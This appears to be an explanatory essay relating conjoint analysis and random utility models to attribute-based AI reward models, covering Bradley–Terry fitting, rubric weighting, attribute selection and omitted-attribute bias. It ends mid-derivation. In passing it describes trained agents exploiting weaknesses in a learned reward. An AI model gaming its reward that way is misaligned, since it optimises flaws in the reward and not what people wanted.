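# Conjoint analysis and its lessons for attribute-based reward models

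## The model that conjoint analysis and reward models share

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for measuring how much people value each property of a product or service. Respondents see whole products, which the researcher has assembled from a list of properties, and choose the one they would take, rather than rating each property separately. In older versions, they rank or rate the products instead. The researcher then estimates the value of each property from many such responses. Marketing researchers developed the method in the 1970s. It has since spread to transport, health and environmental economics, and American courts have let expert witnesses use it to estimate what a patent infringer owes.

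A reward model does a comparable job by giving a number to an AI system's output. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use it to train the system or to pick among its outputs. Attribute-based reward models compute the number from a fixed list of features, such as correctness and length. Their equation is nearly the same as the one conjoint researchers use, so decades of experience with conjoint weights may apply to them too. How much of it applies depends on what else the two methods have in common.

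### From choices to part-worths

Take a food-delivery app. Delivery time is an attribute, and 20 minutes and 40 minutes are two of its levels. A profile is one complete option, with a level for every attribute: 20 minutes, twelve dollars, a restaurant with a rating of 4.5. Conjoint researchers write the value that a person gets from profile *i*, its utility, as

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad V_i = \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik}$$

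Each *x* records a level (for example, 1 if delivery takes 20 minutes and 0 if it takes 40), and its weight β, called the part-worth, is the amount that level adds to the total. The last term, ε, is random and covers influences on the choice that the analyst didn't list, such as mood, a lapse of attention, or an unrecorded property. In this model, called the random utility model, the person chooses the option with the highest total.

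Getting from utilities to choice probabilities takes an assumption about the random part. If the random parts of the options are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing option *i* from a set *C* is the logit formula:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{V_j}}$$

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had worked with a normal distribution in the 1920s. That does about as well for two options, but it gives no such tidy formula for three or more. With only two options, A and B, the logit shrinks to

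$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

and only the difference in utility matters.

Suppose that respondents choose between two meals that are alike except that A arrives in 20 minutes and B in 40, and that 73% take A. Solving the formula for the difference in utility gives the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.995. Everything the meals share cancels out, so 0.995 is the part-worth of the faster delivery relative to the slower. Suppose that in other pairs the meals differ only in price, and 60% take the one that costs two dollars less. That gives ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405, or roughly 0.2 per dollar, so the faster delivery is worth about five dollars. The analyst can also predict a choice that no respondent has faced. If a slow meal costs two dollars less than a fast one, the difference in utility is 0.995 − 0.405 = 0.59 in favor of the fast meal, and about 64% should take it.

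In a real survey, most pairs differ on several attributes at once, so the analyst estimates all the part-worths together by maximum likelihood, finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

### Bradley–Terry

Reward modellers call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to score items from paired comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives each item a hidden strength *p*, so that a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as *e* to the power *r* turns this into the two-option logit, with the reward *r* in place of *V*. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from random scores and derives Bradley–Terry as a special case, under particular assumptions about their distribution. Choice modellers derive the logit from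 random utility in the same way.

The modern use of the formula in AI goes back largely to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The researchers wanted to teach behaviour for which nobody could write down the reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred. A neural network predicted a reward for every moment of a clip. The researchers fitted the network so that the probability of preferring a clip followed the two-option logit, with the clip's summed reward as its utility. The cross-entropy loss they minimised is the negative of the log-likelihood that choice modellers maximise.

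Conjoint analysts and reward modellers also face the same shortage of data. In chess, where ratings rest on a similar formula, a limited number of players meet repeatedly, so each can have a separate rating. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that with language models the "players" are pairs of a prompt and a response, and are about as numerous as the "games". With so few comparisons per response, the modeller has to make the score a function of the response's characteristics. In the usual reward model, that function is a large network that reads the text, and nobody can list its attributes. In an attribute-based reward model, it is typically a weighted sum, as in conjoint analysis. Where developers fit the weights to human choices, the weights are equivalent to part-worths.

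### Scale

No amount of choice data from one survey can determine the absolute size of the weights, because the size of the random part is also unknown. In *Choice with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire writes the logit with a scale parameter μ that multiplies every utility and grows as the random part shrinks. Since μ multiplies each β, the probabilities depend only on the products μβ, and only those products can be estimated. Analysts therefore usually set μ to 1. As μ falls to zero, the attributes stop mattering and every option becomes equally likely, and as μ grows without limit, the option with the highest utility is always chosen.

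A second group of respondents in the meal example might have exactly the same tastes but answer on their phones while doing something else, making the random part twice as large. Only 62% of them would choose the faster meal, and the analyst would report a part-worth of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the first group. Both groups care equally about waiting, because the second group's price weight has also halved and faster delivery is still worth five dollars. The extra noise doesn't change the ratios of weights, at least as long as it is equally large for every attribute. That may not always hold, since models that estimate willingness to pay directly do not always give the same results as models that estimate utilities first and then divide.

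Bierlaire warns that the scale exists even though the data do not identify it, and that it matters when someone applies the model in a particular setting. Choices in a survey and a shop may have different amounts of noise, and adjusting one to the other is a separate field of work.

All of this applies to reward models too. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, partly because comparisons don't determine the rewards' position. They also assumed that 10% of answers were pure guesses, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Such assumptions affect the estimated weights. If a tenth of the respondents in the meal example were guessing, the 73% would imply a part-worth of about 1.13 rather than 1.0. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that some prompts are much harder to judge than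 others. A reward model that ignores this is rather like a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Where judging is hard, choices move towards 50–50, and a model with one scale for all prompts will treat this as a small difference in quality.

A common scale factor doesn't affect which of several answers scores best, because multiplying every score by two doesn't change their order. The factor does matter when developers weigh the reward against something else, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

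### Where the method came from

The name comes from mathematical psychology. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced what they called simultaneous conjoint measurement. They showed that if a person's rankings of combinations of two factors meet certain consistency conditions, each factor can be given a numerical scale so that the sums of the scale values reproduce the ranking. A weighted-sum model can therefore be based on rankings alone, without asking the person for any numbers. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing in 1971. Early studies described products by four or five attributes, often on printed cards, and respondents ranked or rated the cards. Researchers then estimated the part-worths with a simple regression.

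Meanwhile, the economist Daniel McFadden was deriving choice models from random utility and fitting them to people's actual choices. He used data on existing travel to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it opened, and he received a Nobel prize in 2000 for his work on choice. Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and others then combined the two approaches by asking people to choose between the designed profiles of conjoint analysis instead of rating them. One argument for the change was that choosing is more realistic, since shoppers seldom rate things. Another was that random utility gives a testable account of how people choose, while no comparable theory explains what a rating of 7 out of 10 means. American marketers call the result choice-based conjoint, a name Louviere came to reject as misleading. Researchers in health and transport mostly call it a discrete choice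 experiment.

Reward models build on Luce's work too. Under his 1959 choice rule, people choose an option with probability proportional to its value, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the use of Bradley–Terry in AI to this rule. AI developers have also come to favour choices over ratings. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

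### Reward models with a list of attributes

The oldest kind comes from robotics. According to Christiano and colleagues, researchers who learned rewards from human preferences before 2017 worked in small domains, or in continuous ones with about four degrees of freedom. There they could assume that the reward was linear in hand-coded features. For a robot, these are typically physical quantities such as distances and speeds. This kind is the closest to a conjoint study because the list of features is short, the measurements are exact, and the weights come from people's comparisons. Christiano and colleagues stopped using hand-coded features because their tasks were too complex for them.

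With language models the list of features came back, but now other people, or other models, had to measure them. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators rated responses from one to five on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A network trained on such data has one output per attribute. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes the usual method, which fits each output to the ratings by least squares and then combines the outputs in a weighted sum. In one such model, ArmoRM, a second network sets the weights, and its developers fitted that network to preference data with the Bradley–Terry loss. The ratings record how verbose a response is, but only the preference data can show how much verbosity matters to people.

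Rubrics are the newest kind, and by late 2026 they were common in training for tasks without a checkable answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) attaches to each prompt its own list of criteria with weights. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard version, which allows negative weights for things to avoid:

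$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

with *s* equal to 1 or 0 and the result cut off below 0 and above 1.

This looks like a conjoint utility, but the person or model that writes the rubric sets the weights instead of estimating them from choices. Conjoint research has a similar method, the self-explicated approach, in which respondents state how important each attribute is to them. A criterion's stated weight may also differ from its weight in practice. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that when judges give graded scores, criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises its score only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much. The same effect is well known in conjoint analysis, where an attribute's influence on choices depends on both its weight per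 unit and the range of its levels.

Another problem with summing criteria is that a high score on some can make up for failure on others. For example, a rubric for medical answers might give five points for warning of a dangerous drug interaction and one point for each of five matters of presentation. An answer that gives only the warning would score 0.5, and so would a well-presented answer that omits it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, and additive conjoint models have the same property. Shoppers do not always choose this way. Many first rule out any product that lacks a must-have feature and only then weigh up the rest, so some conjoint researchers fit two-stage models.

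Other researchers have tried different ways to repair the sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that the usual reward adds up criteria as if they were independent, though many depend on one another in meaning. It models these dependencies before computing the reward. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use an approach from educational testing that treats the criteria, like exam questions, as indicators of one underlying quality. With a small Qwen model, their method scored 1.7 points above a standard training baseline across four test sets, and 2.8 to 5.6 points above it on the hardest medical and science criteria. The plain sum therefore seems to lose something, though not much on average.

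Some reward models don't fit the shared equation. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tests giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which leaves the judge's weights unknown. Generative reward models write a critique of two responses and then name a winner. These critiques don't reliably show how the model weighs attributes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong models gave a flawed critique in roughly 20 to 30% of the cases where they picked the right response.

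### Where the circumstances differ

A conjoint researcher decides which attribute levels appear together. If a dealer sells only fast, expensive German cars and slow, cheap American ones, his sales records cannot show whether buyers pay for the speed or the country, because the two always come as a pair. A researcher can separate them by including a hypothetical slow German car in a survey. Four attributes with three levels each give 81 possible profiles, but nine well-chosen ones are enough to estimate every part-worth separately. Such a small design works only if the attributes do not interact, and researchers cannot use its data to check whether they do.

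Text samples have no such design, so their attributes can be correlated. A response that covers more tends to be longer and may well be more correct. In HelpSteer, even the definitions overlap. A coherent response should contain no repeated information, a response low in verbosity should have no extra wording, and correctness includes covering everything the instruction required. Someone who fits weights to such data has the same problem as the analyst with the car dealer's records, though the correlations are rarely as strong.

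The survey respondent also reads the attributes. "Delivery: 20 minutes" is on the screen, so the analyst knows the exact level and knows that the respondent could see it. A person comparing two responses from a language model sees only the text. Another person or a model later scores the text for correctness or verbosity, and those scores contain errors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trained a model on the HelpSteer2 dataset and looked at pairs of responses that should have received similar scores for complexity and verbosity. The predicted scores still differed considerably in individual pairs.

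*RM-Bench* (2024) tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on right and wrong answers, each in a short and a long version. Ideally, the correctness score would separate right answers from wrong ones whatever their length, but in mathematics and code the scores overlapped heavily. *RM-Bench* interprets this as a failure to disentangle correctness from other factors. The model may instead have been unable to tell which answers were right; newer models are far better at mathematics. In either case, the "correctness" score used in the weighted sum partly measured something else. The scores also don't show what the human judge responded to, which may be a property that nobody scored.

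A conjoint study usually ends in a prediction, such as the share of customers who would buy a new phone. Firms also use part-worths to design products, but they search among combinations of levels like those in the survey. Two brands, three shapes, three sizes and four amounts of memory give 72 possible phones. A reward model, by contrast, is meant to be maximised by a system that can produce any text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a similar divide between disciplines, in which economists mainly want to infer people's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers take an objective as given and look for the actions that score highest on it.

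A slightly wrong weight may put a market share forecast off by a few points, but optimising against a reward model with the same kind of error favours the responses it scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues had to collect fresh comparisons throughout training, in part to stop their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Lambert adds that developers judge a reward model by how often it picks the response people preferred, and that a model can do well on that measure and still work poorly in training.

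## Choosing the attributes

Conjoint researchers can estimate weights only for the attributes they include, so they must choose the attributes before the survey begins. Health researchers, whose results regulators may act on, have a fairly well-developed procedure for doing this. Developers of reward models face the same task but have published much less about how they do it.

### The conjoint procedure

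In *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health*, Helter and Boehler (2016) reviewed 86 health studies. They found that methods varied a good deal but the work fell into four stages, in which researchers collect raw material, cut it to a short list, remove attributes that would not work in a choice task, and settle the wording. Careful teams then run a small pilot before the main survey.

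Candidate attributes usually come from interviews and focus groups with the people whose preferences the study is about. These reveal attributes that the researchers would not have thought of. A team studying the food-delivery app might start with price, speed and restaurant rating, then learn from a focus group that many customers care whether the courier comes up to the door. A literature review is quicker, but it mostly finds attributes that earlier researchers thought to ask about. *Developing attributes and attribute-levels for a discrete choice experiment*, which concerns micro health insurance in rural Malawi, warns that a list taken from the literature alone can miss attributes that matter to the people being studied. Experts catch other mistakes, such as a treatment effect that is clinically impossible.

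This process tends to produce far too many candidate attributes, so researchers ask participants to rank, vote on or score them, and keep those near the top. Ranking identifies attributes that came up often in discussion but that few people would give anything up for. According to Helter and Boehler, most studies suggest an upper limit of six or seven attributes.

A highly ranked attribute may still be unsuitable. Two attributes may overlap so much that respondents can't imagine one changing without the other. One attribute may be so important that it settles every choice, so the choices reveal nothing about the rest. An attribute may also be nearly a synonym for the overall value the study is meant to explain, as "good service" would be on the delivery app. In their own work on programmes against alcohol misuse, Helter and Boehler dropped "knowing the risks of alcohol" because participants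 thought it covered other items.

The researchers developed the list for that project twice, to see how much the procedure mattered. One version came from open discussion with 12 experts and five focus groups. The other started from 22 candidates in the literature, which the same experts commented on and the same focus groups ranked. The first list had nine attributes and the second had six, with five on both. Divorce, financial difficulties and the use of other drugs came up only in open discussion. Since the same people took part in both versions, the differences must come largely from how the researchers asked them.

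The next step is cognitive testing, in which someone from the target population thinks aloud while working through a draft with a researcher. *Pretesting Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Campoamor, Guerrini and colleagues, 2024) describes 17 such interviews for a survey about police searches of genetic genealogy databases. The team had already searched the literature, interviewed experts and held eight focus groups. Even so, participants understood one attribute, the identification of unknown remains, in such different ways that the team dropped it and later replaced it. Some participants also said they would never support the searches, so neither profile matched their view, and the team added an option to reject both. Neither problem would have been easy to spot in the finished data, because confused people still pick an answer.

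The pilot survey goes to a larger group under real conditions. It reveals problems that a handful of interviews can't, such as a high dropout rate or weights in the wrong direction. For *Treatment preferences of patients with relapsed or refractory multiple myeloma*, researchers interviewed 12 patients, two from each of six countries, and revised whatever the patients had found hard to understand. They then analysed the first 77 patients' responses and found nothing more to change.

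A 2026 review of 28 choice experiments with patients recorded which of these steps the researchers reported taking and whether they explained how each step affected their selection of attributes.

| Step | Studies reporting it | Of those, explained how it shaped the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews or focus groups with patients | 27 (96%) | 14 (52%) |
| Literature review | 21 (75%) | 3 (14%) |
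| Expert consultation | 21 (75%) | 8 (38%) |
| Ranking, voting or scoring | 17 (61%) | 14 (82%) |
| Pilot survey | 13 (46%) | 3 (23%) |
| Cognitive testing | 7 (25%) | 2 (29%) |

Nearly every team talked to patients, but in about half the cases a reader can't tell how the conversations changed the list of attributes. Ranking is reported most clearly, probably because a table of ranks is easy to print. The field as a whole probably does worse, since the reviewers included only papers that described how they had developed their attributes. Trapero-Bertran, Rodríguez-Martín and López-Bastida (2019), in *What attributes should be included in a discrete choice experiment*, looked at a broader set of 72 studies. Only about a quarter had identified their attributes through qualitative work with the target population, and 42% had run no pilot.

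In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on preference studies for medical devices, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *A decade later FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, a study that omits a key benefit or risk may carry little weight with the agency.

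### Long lists and short lists

The 72 studies that Trapero-Bertran and colleagues reviewed used 5.74 attributes on average, and none used more than 12. Most products have more properties than that. Omitting one can distort the weights of the attributes that remain, but each added attribute gives respondents more to read, and they may start to skip some. Choice modellers use the term attribute non-attendance for cases where a respondent gives an attribute no weight.

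Researchers disagree about why respondents ignore some attributes. Some think surveys are too complicated and should be shorter. Others think people ignore what doesn't matter to them, as they would in a shop, in which case a long list does little harm. *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014) tested this with 916 rail travellers. They chose among three tickets described by fare, travel time, and whether they came with a reserved seat, free wifi and the freedom to rebook. After eight choices, they reported which of the last three attributes they had ignored. About two-thirds named wifi, and 16% named all three. Each traveller then made six more choices without the attributes they had reported ignoring. If those attributes had been interfering with the earlier choices, removing them should have changed the values of the others.

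On the whole, people's valuations didn't change in any consistent direction between the two stages. The stages differed statistically across the full sample, mainly because people valued wifi less in the second. But some people had ignored nothing and so saw the same five attributes twice, and their value for wifi also fell, from £4.97 to £3.72. This fall was not quite significant, but it suggests that some drift comes from answering more questions. Choices became noisier among travellers left with only fare and time, and Hess suspects that the task had become too simple to hold their attention.

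Hess also found that people gave some weight to attributes they said they had ignored. Those who claimed to have ignored wifi would still pay about £1.00 for it, compared with £5.02 among the rest. Many of them seem to have meant only that they didn't care much about it. An annotator who claims to ignore formatting may likewise still give it some weight.

Five familiar attributes are not much of a burden, however. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2021) used up to 39. Extra attributes can change people's choices by adding information as well as by tiring them. For example, voters who can see a candidate's policies no longer need to guess them from the party. To measure fatigue alone, the researchers looked for filler attributes that nobody could guess from the main ones. They showed 2,489 people a candidate's party, age, and positions on same-sex marriage and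 health care, and asked them to guess other facts about the candidate. Five of the sixteen possible fillers passed. For the longest lists, the researchers added untested fillers that they expected to be just as unrelated to the main attributes.

New respondents then chose between candidates described by the four main attributes and up to 35 fillers. With no fillers, belonging to the respondent's own party made a candidate 19.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen. With fillers, this effect never fell below 14.7 points. In a second sample, of people less used to surveys, the effect of sharing the respondent's position on same-sex marriage fell from 19.0 points with no fillers to 12.2 with 35.

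These fillers were trivia that respondents could safely ignore. A second experiment, on hotel rooms, used fillers that people might care about, such as the material of the pillows. Adding 18 of them cut the effect of an ocean view from 17.5 points to 8.2, and the effect of having to pay for wireless internet from 30.3 points to 13.1. Even perfectly attentive respondents would have shown some of this drop, because the view determines fewer choices when 18 other attributes can also affect them. The main attributes kept roughly the same importance relative to one another, so the longer list acted much like a reduction in scale. With six fillers, which is closer to what researchers use in practice, the effects kept at least two-thirds of their size.

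Together, these experiments favor the longer list. Its main drawback is noise, which more respondents can offset, but adding respondents can't make up for a missing attribute. Neither experiment removed an attribute that people cared about, though, and Hess regarded removing one as the harder and equally important test.

The case for a short list is even weaker for a reward model, because adding a feature doesn't tire the annotators, who see only the responses. But each added feature means more scoring, and the more the features overlap, the harder it is to estimate a separate weight for each.

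Researchers can also check after a survey whether an attribute played any part in people's choices. *A Formal Test for Attribute Attendance in Conjoint Experiments* describes one method. The analyst takes one attribute level, such as "no plans to look for work" in a survey about immigrants, and randomly reassigns it among the profiles, following the survey's own rules for combining levels. Repeating this many times shows how strong a link between the level and people's choices would arise by chance. If the link in the real data is no stronger, there is no evidence that anyone used the level. In the immigration survey, 36 of 50 levels had a stronger link to choices than chance would produce.

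The test can't distinguish a level that people overlooked from one that they noticed but barely cared about. Its results correlate only moderately with eye-tracking, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.33. In one of the eye-tracking studies, people looked at only 45 to 71% of the cells in an 11-attribute table. The test also works only if the researcher assigned the levels at random under known rules, so reward modellers can't apply it to the preference data they usually have.

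### How the list changes the weights

Even with the right attributes, the choice of levels affects the result. Marketing researchers had noticed by the early 1980s that an attribute looks more important when it has more levels, even if the highest and lowest stay the same. Suppose one version of the delivery survey uses prices of $10 and $14, and another uses $10, $11, $12, $13 and $14. The second will tend to give price a larger weight, even among people with the same budgets. One explanation is that people pay more attention to an attribute with many values. Another is that people who rate or rank options tend to spread their answers across the levels they see. Researchers usually guard against this effect by giving all attributes about the same number of levels.

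FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a draft guideline that drug regulators from several regions endorsed in November 2025, says the range of levels should at least cover the values researchers expect to see in clinical studies. It also advises against extrapolating beyond the levels in the survey.

Splitting an attribute into parts also raises its total weight. Decision analysts found this in the 1980s among people who assigned weights directly. Someone might give "service" 20 points out of 100, but give its parts, "politeness", "packaging" and "accuracy", 12 points each. People seem to start from a roughly equal share for each item on the list and adjust too little.

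With rubrics, the splitting effect can occur without a psychological cause. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for correctness and one for clarity, each worth one point. A correct but unclear answer earns half the points, and so does a clear but wrong one. The author then replaces the clarity criterion with three, each also worth one point: short sentences, no jargon, and a summary at the top. The correct but unclear answer now earns a quarter of the points, and the clear but wrong one earns three quarters. The author may have wanted only to make clarity easier to judge, but has tripled its weight relative to correctness. Qualities that divide easily into checkable parts, such as presentation, will tend to gain weight this way over qualities that don't, such as sound reasoning. Rubric authors can avoid this by first deciding how many points each broad area deserves and then dividing those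 points among its criteria.

Models that estimate their weights from human choices are partly protected against overlapping features. If three clarity features replace one, the fitting procedure can give each a smaller weight, and the predictions need not change much. But this protects only the total weight, which the procedure may divide among the overlapping features almost arbitrarily.

The number of levels matters in rubrics for a different reason than in surveys. A two-level criterion can hide differences between answers or exaggerate them. Suppose a careful judge would score four answers 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for clarity, but may only mark each one "clear" or "not clear". If the threshold is 0.8, all four fail and clarity has no influence on which answer wins. If it is 0.55, the small difference between the second and third answers is worth the criterion's full weight. A graded score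 avoids both problems, but it lets criteria with equal stated weights contribute unequally, as described earlier.

### Who writes the list for a reward model

Developers choose some attribute lists themselves, as NVIDIA did with the five attributes in HelpSteer, while other lists depend on what data is available. ArmoRM's 19 attributes came from the ratings in several existing datasets, so helpfulness appears twice and some of the other attributes are scores for overall quality. Conjoint researchers would have removed the duplication at the third stage because the two attributes overlap, and the overall scores because they are nearly the same as the preference the model is meant to explain. Keeping them hardly matters for predicting choices, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use the weights to learn what people value.

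Experts write many rubrics. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote about 48,500 criteria for 5,000 conversations. This is like the expert consultation step in a conjoint study, on a very large scale. Physicians' criteria are good for catching an answer that omits a drug interaction, but they are less likely to capture what patients want from an answer. The E22 draft says that professionals' preferences may differ from patients' and are no replacement for them.

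Language models increasingly write the criteria too. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model drafted them for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. Conjoint researchers can now take the same shortcut with the open-source survey platform in Brauner's *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), where a language model can suggest attributes and levels. Brauner warns against adopting the suggestions uncritically, because a study's structure should rest on theory and knowledge of the field. The suggestions are probably best treated as a fast literature review, since both tend to return what people have already written.

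None of these routes includes much like cognitive testing or a pilot. The equivalent would be to ask several people to apply a draft criterion to the same responses and see whether they interpret it the same way, then to check on a small sample whether the total score agrees with their overall preferences. Both checks would cost little compared with a training run.

### Whether people can name what they reward

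All the methods so far rely on someone being able to say what matters. The public dataset PRISM can be used to test whether people can do this for AI responses. In late 2023, its participants, who came from around the world, reported how important factuality, safety, creativity, helpfulness and other attributes were to them in an AI system. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

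Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these rated responses from 1,396 people. For each of seven surveyed attributes they built a text proxy, a measure computed from the words alone. For example, the proxy for factual and informative content was the density of numbers and capitalized words, and for safety it was the number of cautionary phrases. They also measured five features that the survey didn't cover: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and the language of refusals and AI disclaimers. They compared only answers to the same prompt.

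Length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusal language subtracted 2.1. Among the proxies, relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points, and cautionary phrases made no difference. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. This rose to 22.6% with the seven proxies added, to 23.1% with the five unasked features added instead, and to 25.6% with both.

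The typical answer had only 57 words, and at that size a longer answer often contains more of what the person asked for. A preference for longer answers therefore doesn't by itself show that people say they want facts but reward length. The density of numbers and capitalized words was also a crude proxy for factuality. It had almost no connection with participants' ratings of how factual their preferred answer was, while length had a clearer connection with those ratings.

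Chen and colleagues mainly asked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. They found no such tendency with the text proxies. For example, people who put factuality first did not give extra points to answers full of names and numbers. The researchers then replaced the proxies with a measure of how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each of the 21 models' answers. With this measure, people did reward an attribute more when they ranked it higher. For each standard deviation higher that a person ranked an attribute, a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's reputation for it was worth about 0.9 extra rating points.

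The seven reputations were very closely correlated (0.92 on average), so the effect could have arisen because good models have good reputations for everything. But it remained, at 0.29 points, after the researchers removed the part that all seven reputations had in common, and it vanished when they deliberately matched each priority with the reputation for a different attribute. People's priorities were therefore related to their ratings, and the first method missed this because it measured the wrong things.

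This only partly helps reward models, because a reputation belongs to a model, while a reward model has to score individual responses. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues also combined all twelve text features to predict how people would perceive each attribute. The predictions were poor, and the strength of their link with priorities fell between the other two results. The researchers did not try a language model as judge. A current one would measure factuality better than a count of capital letters does, so its scores might well match priorities more closely.

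The participants' own comments were more informative about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when only earlier conversations were counted. Participants' relative priorities among the seven surveyed attributes had no detectable connection with the weight they gave length. Asking people why they chose a response would not have helped much either, because their reasons closely followed how well they thought the response did on the named attribute and had very little to do with its measured features. A developer who wants to know how people weigh length should probably ask them about it directly.

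A different list of attributes can lead to a different explanation of the same data. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, also analysed PRISM, using a classifier's scores for qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect and toxicity. They found that a combined measure of reasoning and nuance predicted ratings best. A rise of 0.1 in that measure was associated with about 11% higher odds that a response would be rated top. (They report 18%, because they divided the effect of a full-unit change by ten, but odds compound.) They did not include length as a predictor. Longer answers have more room for reasoning and nuance, so some of the effect they found for reasoning may be due to length, and some of the effect that Chen and colleagues found for length may be due to reasoning.

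The two studies may have found the same effect but labelled it differently. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that people who want AI to reflect their values reward reasoning less than others do. Chen and colleagues unexpectedly found that such people reward length less.

People differ, but knowing something about the individual barely improved predictions in PRISM. A model fitted to everyone's ratings together put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information, which included people's written comments in other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities made no detectable difference, and demographic data made the predictions slightly worse. Replacing the simple model with a more flexible one, without any personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

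The gain is small even though people seem to want different things. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length varies considerably from person to person, with a standard deviation about three-quarters as large as the average weight. But six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated. More data of the same kind may be slow to help. The researchers cite a follow-up, PRISM-X, which brought back 530 participants two years later and found that training on a person's own preferences gave only marginal gains over training on everybody's.

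### Finding attributes in the choices themselves

If people reward length without mentioning it, another option is to collect their choices first and derive the list of attributes from them. Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed one way to do this in 2024, called inverse constitutional AI. A language model reads a pair of responses and the human's choice between them, then suggests a principle that would explain the choice, such as "prefer the more concise answer". After many pairs, the method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the final list consists of those that most often match the human choices.

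Rajiv Movva and colleagues used a more statistical method in 2025. They represented the meaning of each response in a pair as a list of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. They then broke these differences down with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each input with a few features from a large learned set. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how each feature related to people's choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what an opaque reward model could predict. Preferences for these features differed between groups. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while PRISM participants disliked them. Users of a public site for comparing chatbots tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers.

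These methods don't depend on how well people know themselves, but they have weaknesses that interviews don't. They can find only what varies in the data, so if every response is polite, politeness will not appear on the list, even though a focus group would have named it. The description of each feature is a language model's guess. And as with the car dealer's sales records, a feature may predict choices only because it occurs alongside something else that people care about.

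Developers also have to decide which of the attributes that influence annotators they want to reward. Conjoint researchers face a similar choice when their study is for a regulator. The FDA doesn't consider cost in its decisions, so it wants studies meant to inform them to leave cost out, even though patients may care about it. A survey designer can do that by not showing the price, but annotators always see how long a response is. A developer who doesn't want to reward length therefore still has to include it when estimating the weights, and can set its weight to zero afterwards.

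## What a missing attribute does to the estimated weights

Leaving out length, or any other attribute that affects people's choices, changes the estimated weights of the attributes that remain. If the missing attribute tends to rise and fall with an included one, the included one absorbs part of the missing one's weight. If it is unrelated to the others, all the remaining weights shrink by roughly the same proportion. Both effects follow from the random utility model.

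Suppose that people who compare two AI responses care only about accuracy and are indifferent to length. Let *a* be the difference in accuracy between the two responses and *l* the difference in length, each in standard deviations across all the pairs in the dataset. The difference in utility is then

$$U = 1.0\,a + 0\,l + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the random part. Longer responses also tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.6 between *a* and *l*.

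### Misattribution

If nobody has scored the responses for accuracy, the analyst can fit a weight only to length. A response that is one standard deviation longer than its rival is on average 0.6 standard deviations more accurate, so

$$a = 0.6\,l + e, \qquad U = 0.6\,l + (e + \varepsilon)$$

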